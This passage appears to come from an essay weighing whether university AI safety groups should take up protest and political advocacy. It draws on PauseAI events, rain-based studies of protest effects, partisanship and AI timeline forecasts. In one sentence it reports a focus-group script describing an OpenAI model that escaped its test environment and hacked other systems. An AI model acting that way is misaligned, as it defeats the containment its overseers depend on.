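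A university AI safety group would be joining a coalition in which its main concern was one among many. Campaigners have a serious argument for doing so, which is that few people will march about a danger they have only read about. Many more will march about their job or their electricity bill, and once they are there, someone can talk to them about the larger danger. Waging Nonviolence (2025) observed that protests about AI had stayed local and dealt with particular harms, whereas the climate movement had turned scattered concerns into a global demand. At PauseCon, one speaker compared public anger about AI to an avalanche that nobody can control but people might be able to aim. At a local organiser's petition stall, passers-by asked whether the petition was for or against AI, and many signed as soon as they heard "against".

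A legislator may learn from those signatures that the signers hate AI, but not that they want a treaty. Tilly's list is also hard for a broad coalition to satisfy, because each new partner adds numbers but may reduce unity.

About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what was then the largest AI safety protest. Several organisations ran it together, including Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that one of the group's two founders had also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The day ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups.

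PauseAI presented the assembly as a success for its approach. It said that people who had come because of present-day harms had arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. A participant disputed this in the comments. People had sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and then someone had read out a longer list. The participant didn't think anyone had changed their mind. Extinction was on the list because some people had believed in the risk before they came, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

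The same participant was in favour of working with other organisations and didn't mind that some speeches were "dumb", but was mainly disappointed that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI's written positions do mention it, and a volunteer from its Australian branch wrote in a separate comment that they always bring conversations with politicians back to extinction, even though about half of their recruits care more about other problems. So a group can keep to its own message within a coalition, but it has to make a deliberate effort. PauseAI apparently didn't make that effort in London, although it was the organisation best placed to do so.

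Another commenter passed on the more cynical worry that campaigners, who are usually amateurs, may gather public anger only for professional politicians to use it for something else. The US government created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railways, for example, but the railways may have ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies might similarly accept a ban on dangerous research and then obtain an exemption for their own "safety research". The commenter didn't think this was reason enough to stop campaigning. PauseAI answered that a precise demand is harder to twist, and that people angry about AI will find leaders whether or not those leaders include people worried about extinction.

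I find that last point persuasive for a national movement but less so for a student group, which has little chance of steering a coalition of nurses, climate activists and teachers.

An open movement also can't fully control who takes part. Goldman reported that the man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had been active on PauseAI's Discord server, although PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. A university group with an open chat channel already runs some of this risk, and would run more if it became known for protests.

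### Working with AI companies

PauseAI US's wariness of AI jobs is awkward for the many students who want them. At PauseCon, its leaders told volunteers that the organisation does not work with AI companies because people who do are too easily captured by the industry. They supported some technical safety work, but only "cautiously". An employee later wrote that the executive director's moral objection to taking jobs at these companies should cover sales and design staff as well as researchers.

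University groups have sent members to these employers, so a group that campaigned under the PauseAI US name might imply that its own alumni did something wrong. It might also discourage new members who came for the research.

In a comment on the PauseCon account, one reader called it "insane" to support safety research only cautiously. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't believe in the danger and will carry on regardless, so worried people who leave the field can only slow things down a little. An international agreement might stop AI development, the commenter said, but until there is one, somebody has to work out how to make the systems safe. The participant who wrote the account replied that some work sold as safety research actually makes AI more capable, and that some relies so heavily on AI companies for computing power and access to models that the companies can influence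 it. The participant still supported many kinds of safety research, including research into how models work internally.

They disagreed less than it first appeared, since both wanted more good safety research and neither defended bad research. They still disagreed about whether a researcher can stay independent while relying on an AI company, which a student choosing between job offers has to decide for herself.

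Campaigners need researchers too. When a commenter on PauseAI's post said they would rather stick to technical work, a PauseAI Australia volunteer replied that the group's meetings with politicians couldn't work without such research to point to. Volunteers also don't have to adopt every position of the organisation that trains them. At one PauseCon meeting, a congressional staffer asked how the campaigners engaged with AI companies. The official answer was that they didn't, but a participant took over and described conversations with people in the field.

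## What the disagreement turns on

Supporters and opponents of student advocacy agree on most of the facts, including that university groups train some researchers and that politicians hear very little about AI from their constituents. They disagree about whether protest achieves anything, whether it would tie AI safety to one political party, how long human researchers will still matter, and whether the same group has to both train researchers and do advocacy.

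### Does protest help?

Ozden and Glover, in a report for Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, concluded that most protest movements achieve little and a few achieve a great deal. They thought the successes were large enough to justify funding a portfolio of movements. They found solid evidence that protests can change the minds of about 2–5% of the population, and weaker evidence that they change policy. A funder can support many movements and expect a few to succeed, but a student group backs only one, which will probably achieve little.

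Protests tend to happen where people already support the cause, so it is hard to tell whether they create that support. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) checked Social Change Lab's earlier literature review by looking only at natural experiments, most of which use rain. Rain keeps people at home more or less at random, so researchers can compare places that had unexpected rain on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry.

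| Protest | Estimated effect | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.6 points | Passed most checks |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' vote share up 2.5 points | Rain didn't predict attendance, so the researchers built a more complicated weather measure |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Failed: weather a month before the protests seemed to matter almost as much |
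| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote down 5.6 points | Medium quality |

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. A study of 2,758 counties found that rain on that day reduced the Republican vote at a later election. Repeating the analysis with rain on 627 other dates almost never gave as large an effect. Rain didn't increase the Democratic vote, so the rallies probably brought sympathisers to the polls without converting anyone.

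A study of the first Earth Day, in April 1970, found much longer-lasting effects. In places where it rained that day, people surveyed between 1977 and 1993 were less supportive of environmental spending, although this was statistically clear only for those who had been under 20 at the time. Those places also had more birth defects about ten years later, which could reflect weaker pollution control. Rain on other days predicted neither result. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence students, though the effects may take years to appear.

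Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. To test how much unpublished studies that found no effect could change the result, he added one imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The average gain in vote share fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

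It is less clear that these findings apply to a campus AI protest. The nonviolent protests in these studies were huge, nationwide and American, and their demands were fairly mainstream. The Tea Party study estimated a gain of about 13 votes per protester. If the October 2026 walkout drew one or two thousand people and had the same effect per protester, it gained 13,000 to 25,000 votes, spread over 31 states and with no party to receive them. The findings on violent protests also matter, even though no student group is planning violence, because the public may not distinguish a peaceful group from someone who attacks an executive's home.

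Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of an AI protest. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab said there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The lab has since run a randomised trial, which *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) summarises. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On a scale where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

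Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The best message differed between the two studies, but extinction came last in both. However, both studies measured responses to a text, and the lab had warned in its proposal that messages that work in an experiment may not get people to join a campaign.

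The risk of extinction can still persuade people in a meeting. According to the post on the British trial, a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI also used the danger of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians of different parties to publicly support safety measures. A university group that mainly fears extinction therefore has a better precedent for visiting politicians than for holding a rally.

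### Would campus advocacy make AI safety partisan?

Opponents fear that student campaigns would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. The survey behind this worry found that alignment researchers lean left, but they already did before any campus walkout. Party differences in public opinion can also arise without student campaigns. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey of Germans and found that support for legal limits on AI depended strongly on political alignment.

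People on both the left and the right worry about AI, though. *UK AI Compass*, a report on British opinion, found that voters leaving the Labour Party were the most worried about AI. Some were moving to Reform, on the populist right, and others to the Greens, on the left. According to the same post, Gallup found in October 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A majority that large must include many supporters of both parties.

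A message about AI risk can also appeal across the political divide. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. The story began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to possible catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and these participants heard a carefully written script, so the result may not carry over to rallies, where passers-by see a crowd and its placards.

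AI is becoming an election issue whether or not student groups get involved. Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026) describes how protests against data centres and rising public anxiety are reshaping American elections. The industry is also spending heavily. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

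Protests could still make the partisan split over AI regulation worse. After protests in September 2026 in San Francisco, outside OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland, the conservative site Legal Insurrection published a scornful article, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), that presented them as staged. One hostile article doesn't show that any conservative reader became less willing to regulate AI. To find out, someone would have to survey Republicans and Democrats near campuses with and without a protest, before and after it. No such study has been published.

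The Tea Party result gives the opponents some indirect support. Those rallies worked by getting conservatives out to vote, which was what the movement wanted. An AI protest on a mostly left-leaning campus might do the same for the left, which would be of little use to a cause that needs votes from both parties. Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners had to avoid this at all costs.

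Much depends on whom a group works with. Students who join a coalition of progressive organisations become associated with its politics, whether they march or only sign a letter. Students are much less likely to seem partisan if they ask a Republican's office to support a bill with sponsors from both parties.

### How much time is left?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that a company would choose it over the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

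The forecasters' main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

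Only three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Forecasts that change this fast could change again. The forecasters also said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel in April and May, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters, people with an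 unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

The different definitions can't explain a gap of two decades. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone a substantial chance within about a year. The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on a nearer-term question. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with 80% success. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The November forecast is based on newer evidence, so students would be unwise to plan as though they had until 2050.

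A first-year student who joins an introductory course in January 2027 and needs three years to become useful to a good research organisation would be ready in 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that AI will probably have overtaken the best human researchers by then, but she could have twenty years of useful work ahead of her under the expert panel's forecast. Short timelines weaken the case much less for training a graduate student who needs only five to nine months.

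Short timelines weaken the case for building a movement just as much. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who changed public opinion quickly. But as Transformer points out, they needed twenty years after founding their committee in 1787 to get the slave trade banned, and about thirty more to end slavery. A campus movement that began in 2026 with a few dozen people at each rally would have to grow far faster. If little time is left, students have a stronger case for advocacy that needs no movement, such as answering a consultation or explaining AI to a legislator's staff next month.

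Policy could also change how much time there is. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If campaigners won these measures, our first-year student might finish her training in time after all.

### Must one group do both jobs?

Members of MIT AI Alignment, the university's AI safety group, have been campaigning without using their research group's name by organising through MIT Radius, a campus ethics programme. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded Radius during the Vietnam War as the Technology and Culture Forum, and it later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. Jamie Feinberg, writing in Marx's *Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT* (2026), reports that the students supported proposed AI regulation in the state legislature and joined the October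 walkout.

So members of at least one university AI safety group took part in the walkout, though not in their group's name. A workshop at MIT a week beforehand, apparently one of the Radius series, invited people to help organise the walkout. On the sign-up form, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), they could also say whether they wanted a continuing role in an "action network", possibly as leaders. The workshop was about labour, democracy and inequality. Another was to cover surveillance cameras on campus, graduate students' contracts and the use of AI in class. Students who came because they feared extinction would again have been part of a broader coalition.

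At the Radius kickoff in September, a doctoral student asked who was scared about AI safety, and all of the roughly fifty students there raised their hands. Three years earlier, hardly anyone had admitted to concerns at an AI symposium of about a hundred MIT students and researchers. Opinion at MIT may well have changed, but people who attend an ethics programme's event are also more likely to be worried than people who attend an AI symposium.

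The arrangement has practical advantages. MIT AI Alignment doesn't have to vote on a bill, and a member who dislikes the walkout can keep coming to the group's events without appearing to endorse the protest. The students also get a programme with a director and decades of experience in supporting protest. But the same people still have to find the time, and a professor or employer who reads Feinberg's article will connect the protest with MIT AI Alignment because the article names the group while describing it.

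The article is also sympathetic, since Feinberg is one of the students it describes. Marx, who edits an arts magazine, asked for it after complaining in an editorial that local campuses were not mobilising against AI. The article shows that students can organise this way, but nobody has reported whether doing so protects the research group's reputation.

Other movements offer some evidence on how one group's protests affect separate, more moderate organisations. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group itself said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to the issue, and more moderate organisations then won policy changes. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement around AI safety, argues in his newsletter that such a movement would instead lead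 people to associate reasonable organisations with protesters they see as cranks. Transformer covers both cases. A research club is probably less protected from being associated with protesters than Britain's moderate insulation groups were, because its own members may be protesting.

Most universities have no equivalent of Radius. Students there who want to campaign would have to join a group off campus or start a second club, which takes more of the organisers' time than adding a campaign to the existing one.

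### A worked comparison

With some invented numbers, it is possible to see how these disagreements fit together. Suppose a group can spend a semester either on a campaign or on its usual courses. The campaign is the better choice if

pB − C > nVd

Here p is the chance that the campaign brings about a policy that would not otherwise have happened, B is the value of that policy, and C is the credibility the group loses by campaigning. For the courses, n is the number of extra people they would bring into the field, V is the value of each one's work, and d is the share of that value that arrives in time to matter.

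Suppose the courses would bring in one extra person, and the campaign's downside would equal a fifth of the value of that person's work, so n = 1 and C = 0.2V. If half of the work arrives in time, d is 0.5 and the campaign is the better choice when pB is more than 0.7V. If timelines are so short that only a tenth arrives in time, d is 0.1 and pB only has to exceed 0.3V.

If the policy is worth a thousand times as much as one person's career, the campaign needs about a one in 1,400 chance of success to be worthwhile in the first case, and about one in 3,300 in the second. Nobody knows whether a thousand is the right multiple, or whether a student campaign's chance of success is even that high. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite answers because they guess differently at these two numbers.

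Short timelines may also reduce p, because the campaign has less time to succeed. The threshold falls from 0.7V to 0.3V, so if p falls by more than about 57%, shorter timelines make the campaign a worse choice. But a good reputation is also worth less to a group with little time to use it. If C shrinks along with d, the two thresholds become 0.6V and 0.12V, which favours campaigning more.

The formula leaves out several effects. A protest might attract recruits as well as repel them. It might also make a good law less likely, which would make p negative, and the damage to credibility could spread to organisations that had no say in the decision to protest. More safety researchers might help AI companies move faster, which would make V smaller than it looks. The formula also leaves out the effects on the students, who might learn a lot from a campaign or risk their visas by getting arrested.

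It also assumes that campaigning takes time that would otherwise go into training researchers, which is truer of organisers than of ordinary members. If members do the campaigning in their own time, n is close to zero, and pB only has to be greater than C.
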